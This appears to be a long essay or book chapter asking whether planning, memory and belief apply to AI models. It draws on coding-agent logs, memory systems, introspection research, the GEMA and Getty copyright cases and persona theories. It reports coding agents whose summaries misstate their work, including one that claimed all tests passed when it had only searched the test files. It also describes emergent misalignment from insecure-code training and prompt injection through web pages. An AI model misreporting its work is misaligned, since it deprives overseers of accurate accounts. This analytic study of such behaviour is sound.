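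Departing from the plan didn't seem to do any harm. Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code after a session that strayed far from its plan than after one that stayed close to it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that plans are resources for action and don't control it. Someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a route between the rocks, but once in the water will respond to the current. The plan still helps by putting the canoe in a good position to start. An agent's list may be useful in the same way, even if the agent abandons a quarter of it.

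Suchman also thought that actions look planned partly because people describe them that way afterwards. The agents' final reports offered a way to test this. In general, the reports resembled the plan no more than they resembled the log. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to follow the log closely. The further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of about 0.55. Both measures rely on the same log, so some of this correlation could come from actions that the researchers sorted into the wrong type. The researchers don't claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

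The reports were also very short compared with the work. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. One agent reported that all tests had passed when its log showed only searches of the test files. It is unclear how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, but it accepted 67% of a sample of claims in which a human checker accepted 36%, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

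### The three tests applied to plans

If a program searches for a sequence of actions, renaming the actions should make no difference, but changing what an action does should change the plan. The classical planner LAMA behaves this way, so an engineer can use the explanation "it searched for a plan" to predict its behaviour and work out what to alter. The explanation fits language models less well as long as they score lower on problems disguised by renaming. A classical planner stops once it has output the sequence, and an engineer has to add other software to watch for failures. People may expect too much of either kind of system here, because a person who has worked out a plan usually notices when a step goes wrong and thinks again.

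If a model is planning to end a line on "rabbit", then giving it a new ending should make it change the middle of the line to lead up to that ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this. The larger Qwen-3 models also changed the middle of the line, but the new words made the new rhyme no easier to reach. Their rhymes fit the simpler account that the model looks up the sound it needs near the end. Internal plans do best on the second test, because researchers could replace one word in the plan and get a different line. Inferences we would make about a poet are less safe for a model. A poet who has planned a line can normally say so, but Claude's account of how it adds numbers gives little reason to expect this from a model. Holding a rhyme in mind for one line also doesn't suggest that the model has longer-term plans.

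It isn't clear that written plans pass even the first test. Almost every coding session involves reading files, editing them and running commands, so a description that mentioned only these steps might match the logs about as well as the agents' own plans did. Researchers could check this by comparing each log with a plan from another session. They could also edit an agent's to-do list before it starts, to see whether the text affects the work. Punishing a model for what it writes is a poor substitute for that experiment, as Google's run showed. We also expect a colleague who drops a step to mention it, but an agent's report may be biased towards the original plan. A developer who needs to know whether the tests ran should therefore look for the test command in the log.

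## Memory: weights, context and stored notes

A coding agent's log may hold a complete record of what it did, but the agent can use that record in a later session only if a program copies it back into the context. A person can usually remember running the tests that morning without reading anything. People use the word "memory" for both. Even in humans, the word covers several different abilities, as psychologists found long before language models existed.

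### Kinds of human memory

Working memory holds what a person is currently using, such as the digits they carry in mental arithmetic. It has room for perhaps four items, which disappear within seconds unless the person keeps attending to them. Long-term memory can last a lifetime. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory, for facts such as that Lisbon is in Portugal, from episodic memory, for events such as one's first day in Lisbon. Long-term memory also includes procedural memory, for skills such as riding a bicycle.

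A person can lose one kind of memory and keep another. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, but each day he believed he had never tried it before. In healthy people the kinds are harder to separate. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) notes that they interact, and that memories seem to change gradually from one kind into another. For example, someone who has visited Lisbon many times may know the way to the station without recalling any particular visit.

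Remembering an event also involves reconstructing it. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32% of those who had read "smashed into" said they had seen some, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit".

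Many philosophers also hold that someone remembers an event only if their present memory comes from their own experience of it in the right way. Suppose someone finds their own diary entry about a trip they have completely forgotten. The trip caused the entry, and the entry causes them to believe they went, but they have relearned that the trip happened and still don't remember it.

### One fact in four stores

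Suppose a user called Nadia tells a cooking assistant that she is allergic to peanuts. Her sentence goes into the context, and attention lets the model draw on it when it later writes a recipe. If Nadia then reports that a new test found no allergy, both sentences stay in the context, and the model has to rely more on the later one.

A long context doesn't guarantee that a model will use the current version of a fact. In the 2025 paper *Unable to Forget*, Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun gave models streams of updates, in which each new value replaced an earlier one, and asked only for the latest values. Accuracy fell towards zero as the replaced values accumulated, even though the latest values came just before the question. The models tended to give outdated values, and telling them to ignore the earlier ones helped little. Newer models may do better.

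If Nadia asks the assistant to forget the allergy, her request adds another mention of it to the context. Deleting the original text removes the fact from the context completely. Markers in the context separate a user's messages from documents and instructions, so the model can usually tell that Nadia mentioned the allergy herself. But models sometimes treat text in a document as if the user had written it, which is why attackers hide commands in web pages.

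The attention cache holds the keys and values the network has already computed from these words. Those for positions after Nadia's sentence may also reflect the allergy, because the network drew on her sentence when computing them. A developer who deletes the sentence therefore has to recompute the cache from that point on, or the allergy may continue to affect the recipes.

A saved note can outlast the conversation. Either the model calls a tool to save the fact, or a separate program goes through the conversation and extracts what seems worth keeping. The product might store the line "User is allergic to peanuts". Next time, the software may paste in every note it has, or it may search for relevant ones. A common search method turns the new message and each note into lists of numbers, $q$ and $n$, and compares their directions:

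$$\text{similarity}(q, n) = \frac{q \cdot n}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert n \rVert}$$

The software then pastes the few highest-scoring notes into the context. If Nadia asks for a Thai dinner, notes that she likes spicy food and owns a wok may score higher than the one about peanuts. The model might then suggest chicken with peanut sauce, even though the product still has the peanut note.

What happens to a contradicted note depends on the memory system's design, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) lists several. Among them, systems that extract facts and update them may replace Nadia's old note, systems that store text first and search it later may keep both notes and retrieve only the old one, and temporal knowledge graphs can record when each note was true. Deleting a single note is easy, but information about the allergy may remain in the chat history or in another note that depended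 on it, such as "prefers almond butter".

A bare note also doesn't show whether Nadia stated the allergy or the assistant guessed it from the recipes she turned down. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) suggests storing events with their time, participants, source and task, which would let the model check which it was.

Nadia's allergy could affect the weights only if the developer later trained a model on her conversation, and even then one sentence would normally have little effect. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI*, quotes an explanation of why this happens in an image generator. Training adjusts the weights using small batches of examples, and the examples in a batch compete, so the weights change most consistently where many examples agree.

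If the weights did absorb the fact, nobody could look it up or replace it as a separate item. Further training might make the new answer more likely, but the old one could survive in some form, as it did in the attempts to change where a model places the Eiffel Tower and to remove hazardous knowledge. The weights also keep no general record of where facts came from. Human semantic memory has a similar gap, since most people know that Lisbon is in Portugal but not who told them.

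### Where human expectations fail

An AI assistant can forget abruptly, whereas people expect forgetting to be gradual. A friend might first forget how bad Nadia's reaction was, then which nut caused it, and after some years that she had an allergy at all. In a very long conversation, the assistant may have her exact words at one message and none of them at the next, because the software dropped the oldest text to make room. A saved note doesn't fade. The interference that Wang and Sun found worsens gradually, but as similar text accumulates rather than as time passes.

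People also expect someone they deal with regularly to learn from the experience. A friend who cooked for Nadia every week would get better at guessing what she likes, even without keeping records. An assistant with fixed weights can improve in this way only if its notes about her improve.

When an assistant reads a stored note and opens a conversation with "I remember you're allergic to peanuts", it is more like someone reading a diary they found than someone recalling their own past. An older model, since withdrawn, may have written the note, and the new model can use it just as easily.

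Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question how much this matters. In 1998 they described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook, carries it everywhere and trusts what he finds there. They argued that the notebook stores his beliefs much as other people's brains store theirs. An agent's notes might also store its beliefs if it reliably found them when it needed them, though the Thai dinner example suggests it may not. The argument works best for facts. If Otto read in his notebook that he had visited a museum in May, he would know that he had been there but still not remember the visit.

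### Holding something in mind

Researchers often compare the context to working memory. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) treats a model's immediate context window as its short-term memory. Both contain what the system is using at the moment. But a context can contain a whole book, word for word, for as long as the conversation lasts, while a person can hold a few items in working memory and work on them without writing anything down.

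Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested this second ability in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025). They asked a model to think of a number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, and then, in many separate runs, asked whether it was thinking of 1, or of 2, and so on. If the model always settles on exactly one number before the question arrives, the chances that it will say "yes" must satisfy

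$$\sum_{n=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } n\text{?"}) = 1$$

The total is still 1 even if the model has a favourite number. A model that answers "no" to every question has a total of 0 and can't have had any number in mind. For most of the models tested, the total was well away from 1.

The design of a language model allows it to choose a number and keep it. When Claude wrote a couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began and affected the rest of that line. But a model can also write "I've thought of one" without choosing a number, since those words are a likely continuation either way. A model that reasons in writing can include the number in its reasoning, but it loses the number if the product removes that reasoning from the context before the user's next message.

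### Human categories in agent designs

Agent designers took the categories of human memory from earlier computer models of thought. SOAR separated procedures from other knowledge, and ACT-R expressed skills as rules for what to do under given conditions. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* describes both as forerunners of current designs. The CoALA framework applied the categories of working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory to agents built on language models. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, it has become a default way to classify them.

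*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains the scheme with an agent that handles returned goods. Each past request is an episodic record. After hundreds of requests, the agent might write a general rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days can have an express replacement. The rule goes into semantic memory, and a stored script for processing returns is procedural memory. When a new request arrives, the software puts the script, the rule and the details of the case in the context.

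The scheme leads designers to check different things for each kind of record, such as whether an event has a date or whether a script works on new cases. It also draws attention to the difficulty of turning records of events into general rules. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this step fragile and hard to validate, whether developers write the rules or a language model periodically summarises the records. For example, the records might show that staff have usually granted express replacements, and the agent might save this as company policy even though nobody adopted such a policy.

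Some surveys make stronger claims for the human categories. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) adds sensory memory to the usual four and calls the five a minimal and complete set. It treats prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, as a combination of the others. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) argues that agent memory built on the human categories retrieves what has happened but doesn't track what remains to be done. This is a reason to doubt that combining the other kinds of memory easily produces prospective memory. When two such systems had only their retrieved records to work from, they completed at most 2 of the 128 tasks in each condition, and most often failed by leaving something out.

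That result shows that retrieval was inadequate for those tasks. But humans have prospective memory, so the result could equally suggest that designers borrowed too little from psychology. Testing whether the borrowing helps would require comparing agents that differ only in whether they divide their records into the categories psychologists use for human memory. Existing benchmark scores are a poor substitute for that comparison. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* cites a survey of eleven designs which found that many systems already score near the top of the benchmarks, and that scores change with the model that grades the answers and the model that runs the agent. A design with an "episodic memory" could therefore rank first for reasons unrelated to that component.

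*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies memory inside models by how the information is represented, how it is updated and how long it lasts. For someone who needs to correct or delete the record of Nadia's allergy, this is more useful than classifying the record as semantic or episodic, because a developer couldn't tell from those labels whether it was in a file or in the weights.

Agent systems that borrow the human categories of memory also lack some features of human memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that people reconstruct the past, whereas most agent systems retrieve stored text verbatim. It concludes that agents have an accurate record but lack the human capacity to distort and reshape memories. This is true of a stored transcript, but many systems store summaries written by a language model, and these can contain errors even when retrieved verbatim.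 If the agent later summarises its summaries, the record may drift from the event much as a human memory does.

### Recalling an earlier internal state

An agent that searches its notes retrieves text. Within one conversation, a model can also use the results of its earlier computation, stored in the attention cache, which might be closer to remembering its own thoughts. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this possibility on several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

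In one experiment, Lindsey gave models an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then put a random word, such as "bread", in the models' replies and asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by checking what it had been about to say at the time. To test which it was doing, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when someone asked about each word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for that word. Lindsey then added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. The text stayed the same, so a model that only reread it should still have called the word an accident.

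With the pattern added, the models more often accepted the word as their own. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. Adding the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intention, didn't have a similar effect. The models therefore seem to have used something they had computed before the word appeared. Lindsey suggests that parts of the attention mechanism compare a word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction of what it would say.

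This is a real but narrow form of recall. The experiment covered 50 sentence-word pairs, and the effect shows that researchers can give a model a false memory of an intention. The models also invented reasons why "bread" had come to mind. People did something similar in experiments by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and when the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph, many gave reasons for choosing it.

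Other experiments in the study show more clearly how reliable this access is. When Lindsey added a pattern and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, Opus 4.1 noticed and named it about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without a pattern, none of the standard models claimed to notice one. When asked more vaguely whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave a convincing answer in only 2 of 50 trials. Lindsey also asked models either to repeat a sentence or to name the word they were thinking about while reading it. All of them did much better than chance at distinguishing the sentence from the injected word.

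Saved notes don't preserve this kind of access. A later session receives only the text, and the same weights reading the same text would normally recompute the same states. The artificial pattern for "bread" is an exception because nothing in the text would recreate it. A later model could read the note "I said bread by accident" and learn what an earlier one had concluded, but it could not check that conclusion against the earlier activations.

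### Whether a trained model contains what it learned from

Copyright law gives courts a practical reason to decide what a model's weights contain. If they contain copies of songs or photographs, a company may infringe copyright by having or distributing the model, even before anyone uses it. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave apparently opposite answers a week apart.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the images that the model produced. It also dropped its claim about training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. That left the question of whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying photographs, not because they contained its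 photographs.

The High Court rejected this. As Sookman reports, the judge held that an infringing copy must contain a copy, or have contained one, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never contained one. The judge described the weights as the product of patterns and features the model had learned. An expert had pointed out that one dataset used in training takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes. Since the dataset has roughly five billion images, the weights have less than one byte per image.

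This calculation shows that the model can't have kept all of its training images, but it could still have kept some. A model could use a small part of its capacity to reproduce images that appeared very often in its training data, much as people forget most of what they read but can still recite a few poems. The court didn't have to decide whether this had happened, because Getty hadn't claimed that the model contained its photographs.

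In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The parties agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. When a user simply asked for the words of a song, ChatGPT produced a clearly recognisable version of the original, sometimes with altered words. LG München I (2025), the regional court in Munich, concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them under German and EU law.

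OpenAI replied that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this with a puzzle of 13 small tasks. One task asked for another word for "without breath", another for six times six, and together the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the puzzle supported GEMA. A user who supplies nearly every word through clues learns little about what the model has retained. GEMA's short questions supplied only a title, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

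The court needed to find only that the lyrics could be got out of the model again, not that the weights held a separate record of any song. It compared the model with an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still counts as a copy, and with a kind of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture. It thought it irrelevant whether one says that the model stores the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, that its weights reflect what it has learned. EU law allows some copying for automated analysis of texts, but the court held that this exception didn't cover complete lyrics that remained in the model.

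German scholars disagree about the reasoning. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it essentially convincing, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work. Peukert's objection resembles Ramsey and colleagues' argument that a network with distributed information has no separate beliefs. The comparison with JPEG files doesn't fully answer this objection, because a JPEG scatters the data of one picture, while a model uses the same weights for countless texts. But the court's position doesn't depend on that comparison. If a short request reliably produces a whole song, the information must come from somewhere other than the request.

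The two courts therefore disagree less about how models work than it first appears, because a model can contain nine songs without containing most of its training data. The Munich judges had lyrics in front of them, whereas the London judge had no claim of memorised photographs to consider.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics in its outputs or in the model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). A filter could block the outputs but wouldn't change the weights. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, so they may need a licence or a retrained version.

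Neither decision is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, the law firm MME (2026) reports. That appeal was still pending when the regional court largely ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. The Suno judgment isn't final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 because no court had considered the point before and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty was due to argue the case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A key question for that court is whether a model must store an actual copy to count as an infringing copy, according to Burges Salmon's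 *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

### Memory and the three tests

Some uses of "memory" predict new behaviour well. If GPT-4o has memorised a song, other simple requests should also produce the lyrics. GEMA submitted outputs from further prompts, including some that first asked for the guitar chords, and these also contained the lyrics. The description "it writes typical German pop lyrics" wouldn't have predicted that. For saved notes, "remembers" predicts behaviour less well than the technical description does. "The assistant remembers that Nadia is allergic" predicts that it will leave peanuts out of every recipe. "The software pastes in the notes most similar to her message" also predicts that it might include peanuts when her message doesn't closely match the allergy note.

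The notes do best on the second test, because a developer can correct or delete a note and see the recipes change. Lindsey could also change what a model accepted as its own word by altering the earlier state it consulted. Memorised text in the weights is much harder to alter, although the evidence that it is there may be very good.

Other inferences based on human memory are risky for all of these stores. When a friend says she remembers Nadia's allergy, Nadia can ask how she found out and expect her to recognise a new test result as a correction. The assistant may have only an undated line written by another model. If Nadia asks it to forget the allergy and it replies "Done, I've forgotten it", the software may have deleted the note, or the model may have written that reply while the note remains stored.

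## Which entity has the belief: model, conversation or character

When an assistant writes "I've forgotten it", it isn't obvious what "I" refers to. People rarely have this problem with one another, because folk psychology assumes that each living body has one subject, who lasts as long as the body does. Anyone who wants to know what Nadia believes can ask her.

Suppose Ana and Ben, who live in the same town, are using the same chatbot at the same time. Ana mentions that the old bridge has just closed for repairs. Ben says he has heard that it reopened this morning. Each then asks whether they can drive across, and the chatbot tells Ana that she can't and Ben that he can. The same weights produced both answers. A server in Virginia computed Ana's first reply and a server in Texas computed her second, while both were also handling other people's conversations. Her third question looked difficult,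 so the company's software sent it to a larger model. Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that GPT-5 sometimes routes individual messages to different models.

If a colleague gave Ana and Ben these answers within a minute of each other, we would think she was confused or lying to one of them. Whether the chatbot contradicted itself depends on what "itself" refers to. Beckmann and Butlin point out that even someone who treats an AI system's beliefs as a useful fiction has to settle this, because the fiction must still specify who believes what.

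### The model and the machine

The most familiar answer is that the model has the beliefs. This fits the way people talk about what "Claude" or "ChatGPT" thinks, and it explains why Ana and Ben would get the same answer about the capital of Portugal. David Chalmers rejects it for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model is an abstract function and does nothing until a machine runs it. It doesn't change during a conversation. Its behaviour also varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits all of it. Attributing the beliefs to the running model can meet the first objection, but the second is harder to answer, because the news about the bridge is in Ana's context and not in the weights.

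With people, the physical thing that does the processing is the right place to look for the believer, but nothing in the data centre corresponds neatly to the partner Ana seems to be talking to. If the believer were the server in Texas, it would have joined her conversation halfway through, and it would have any beliefs it had picked up from the other users it was serving. A single reply also often needs several chips.

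### The conversation

A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. If virtual instances have the beliefs, Ana and Ben were dealing with two believers, and neither contradicted itself. The forum essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's argument that a virtual instance can be a real thing even when it is scattered over several data centres. He compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines around the world, yet customers can put things in it and find them there later.

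Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers a slightly different entity, because a virtual instance ends when the software switches to another model. In the definition that Congdon quotes, the successor of an instance is whichever instance next receives the conversation's history, including the latest message and reply. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. Ana was therefore talking to one thread throughout, even though a larger model answered her third question. (Chalmers attributes only quasi-beliefs to it.)

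Congdon tests this idea by imagining software that alternates between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and expects that the text would still be coherent. Congdon concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of single tokens. But under Chalmers's definition, this would still be one thread, since the history passes from one model to the other each time. The case is better evidence that coherent text doesn't have to come from a single believer.

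Beckmann and Butlin also think that a change of model brings a change of mind, because one model can't use another's attention cache and has to compute its own from the transcript. Suppose the switch happens just after Claude has written "His hunger", while its features for "rabbit" are steering the line towards that rhyme. The new model receives the two words but not the plan, and might continue "grew into a lifelong habit" instead. What Ana said about the bridge would survive the switch because it is in the text. It is therefore reasonable to attribute beliefs to the thread when the conversation records them, but not unwritten states such as the plan for the rhyme.

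### Birch's doctors

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any lasting subject takes part in these conversations. His 2025 paper *AI consciousness: A centrist manifesto* is mostly about whether chatbots could be conscious, but its argument about continuity applies to belief too:

1. Someone is present throughout a conversation only if their later mental states depend on their earlier ones in the right way, as a memory depends on an experience.
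2. Each step of a chatbot conversation is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only the text connects it to the next.
3. A text is too thin a connection.
4. So the lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

To support the third step, Birch describes how British patients used to see the same doctor at every appointment and now often see a new one who reads their notes. Birch argues that even if the old doctor left complete transcripts, nobody would accept that patients in effect still had the same doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the new doctor differs from the old one in far more than the notes. If the new doctor were an exact duplicate, with the same memories and dispositions, patients might well feel they had the same doctor. Two runs of the same model are duplicates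 in this sense.

Beckmann and Butlin attack the second step, because attention carries forward much more than the words. The 64,000 links they count for the 101st token in Llama 3 70B come from eight attention heads in each of 80 layers, each linked to 100 earlier positions:

$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

With 128 numbers per link, a single prediction can draw on about 8.2 million numbers from earlier in the conversation. They include states that resemble beliefs and intentions, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit". Birch also mentions that many current models send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin answer that these models still use the same attention layers for every token, so the links remain.

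The text and the weights determine all 8.2 million numbers, so the size of that figure doesn't settle the dispute. When a conversation moves to another server, the software usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript because copying it would use too many resources. Birch is right that only the text is transferred in that case. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the same model will then recreate almost the same states, so the continuity survives the interruption.

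Birch accepts that each step might rebuild suitable beliefs and desires, but thinks they would differ too much from the earlier ones, partly because the software picks tokens at random. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* answers with the example of a person who lists five things to do, gives each a probability, and promises to do whichever a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk, which had only a 10% chance, the person who takes it is still the person who wrote the list.

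A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives better evidence than the count of links. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being, and altered the cached keys and values for the model's own earlier words without changing the text. When they asked the unaltered version ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered version called itself a language model every time. The earlier computation therefore affected the reply separately from the words. But a new server would have rebuilt the cache from the text, which would have removed the alteration.

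This much continuity is probably enough for belief. If Ana's remark about the bridge puts the network into a state that shapes its answer five messages later, that state does what a belief would do, even if a second server had to recreate it. A lasting conscious subject, which is Birch's real concern, might need more.

### Simulated characters

The belief might instead belong to the character whose voice the model writes in. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus described a pretrained language model as a simulator, which can produce a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist depending on the text it has to continue. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds published an account of language models' output as role play the following year. Shanahan has described a model as playing a distribution of characters at once. In a game of twenty questions, for instance, a model asked to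 give its final answer again may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

On this account, it is hard to identify anything that holds the belief. The simulator produces a conspiracy theorist character without believing the conspiracy theory, and the characters are too numerous and short-lived to be good candidates.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer the Assistant, the character that later training brings out, as a more stable candidate. They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

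In their account, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the reply that the model is trained to give, training works roughly like this:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose the network assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being helpful and 1% to it being malicious. A helpful Assistant would add an unrequested security hole to someone's code 0.1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 83%. If the prompt had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

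This explains a result that Jan Betley found by chance. Betley had trained a model on insecure code for another experiment. When Betley asked it about its values, it described itself as misaligned. Betley and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give violent advice and express hostility to humans in response to unrelated questions. A version trained on secure code didn't. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, goes away when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

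If the network is like an author, a wrong answer could be its own mistake or the character's. A character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author wants the character to be wrong, or because the author doesn't know better. Marks and colleagues suspect that an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because the network doesn't know the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 once denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and corrected itself in the next sentence, and they suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant but did it badly. This may be right, but it is hard to refute, because almost any behaviour that doesn't seem human could count as a bad portrayal. Attributing ignorance to the network also makes it a candidate for having beliefs again, because something that can be ignorant of a fact sounds like something that could have known it.

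*The Persona Selection Model* describes training as leaving a range of possible Assistants, which each conversation narrows further. The Assistant's traits can therefore vary with context, so "The Assistant believes that the bridge is closed" is incomplete unless it specifies a conversation.

### Directions for a character

If a character is to be a believer, something should hold it together from one reply to the next. Chen and colleagues found part of an answer inside the network. They prompted a model to display a trait, such as flattery, then prompted it to suppress that trait, and subtracted the average activations:

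$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

The result is called a persona vector. Adding it to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. When narrow training changes a model's character, the activations shift along such vectors. Wang and colleagues found that the feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o had also been active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Training on insecure code seems to have brought out a character that the network could already write.

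Lu and colleagues studied a wider range of characters by having three models answer questions in 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most. Explaining 70% of the variation took four directions in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. When a user kept asking a model about its own experience, the model drifted away from the teacher end and began to claim that it was conscious. The claims stopped when the researchers limited the drift. In other tests, the same limit cut harmful replies from 83% to 41% in Qwen 3 32B without making it worse at mathematics, according to the newsletter article *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*.

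Beckmann and Butlin use such findings to distinguish a change of character from acting. In work they cite, models that played historical figures mostly kept their internal representations of what is true, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed further into the part does not. So the belief a chatbot expresses while playing Charles Darwin may belong to nobody, just as an actor's lines don't express the actor's opinions. This evidence is early and comes mainly from small models.

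### Two ways for a character to believe

Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think a new being has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. He calls this being Aura. A conversation that begins with the ordinary assistant and ends with Aura might contain one believer that has changed, or two believers, one after the other.

Beckmann and Butlin call the second possibility the instance-persona view. On this view, each believer has a coherent set of values, which makes its behaviour easier to predict. But Phineas Gage's personality also changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, and most people would say he survived. Like Gage, Aura can still access what came before the change, because the cache covers the whole conversation, so if she is a new believer, she starts with another believer's memories.

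The model-persona view instead counts every appearance of Aura in the same model as one believer. If a user loses an account and later coaxes the same model back into the character, it seems natural to say the user has found Aura again. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a character in the television series *Pantheon*, an uploaded engineer whose captors run many copies of him at once and wipe their memories every day. The copies know nothing of each other but share his skills and temperament. A drawback of the view is that one mind may be told opposite things in two conversations and believe both, though Beckmann and Butlin don't consider this much odder than a person believing different things at different times. The view also requires characters with fairly sharp boundaries, and only one study has mapped them in any detail.

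Keeling and Street place the character in the conversation instead of in the model. They start with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard. We can predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen, but attributing beliefs to the two players works at least as well and also explains what happens when somebody breaks character, so the game involves only two minds. They argue that a chatbot's character has no equivalent player behind it, because many runs and sometimes several models produce its words, and the network has no coherent psychology of its own. They also deny that the user merely imagines the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines that his volleyball is a friend. Two people who made separate predictions about the volleyball's opinions could not check them, whereas a chatbot's replies can show that both people's predictions are wrong.

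Keeling and Street defend this view only for people who accept interpretationism. They also think the character emerges as the user and the model each try to predict the other, but Mythos 5 carried out its attack with no human partner. If it had beliefs about the network during that run, those beliefs can't have depended on a user's expectations.

### Recognising a character

Regular users often say that a piece of writing is "so Claude", even if they have never seen it before and don't know which model or conversation it came from. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo. The listener has identified a way of playing, which a good imitator could share. Similarly, another model could write in Claude's style, and Claude can write in other styles.

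Loi proposes that users may be responding to real dispositions, such as a habit of picking out whatever an argument depends on and labelling it. They may instead be noticing favourite phrases or repeating a public stereotype. To find out, researchers would have to remove the branding and familiar phrases and see whether people still agreed about replies to new kinds of task. Nobody has run this test yet. Even if people did agree, this would show only that the same character had reappeared. The user who recovers Aura recognises her manner, but the new conversation contains none of the beliefs she formed in the old one unless someone supplies them.

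### One inconsistent believer or two

The candidates give different counts of believers in the same situations:

| If the believer is | Ana and Ben get opposite answers | The software switches models mid-conversation | The assistant turns into Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | one | two | one |
| the physical instance | depends on the servers | two | depends on the servers |
| the virtual instance | two | two | one |
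| the thread | two | one | one |
| the character in one conversation (instance-persona) | two | two | two |
| the character in one model (model-persona) | one | two | two |

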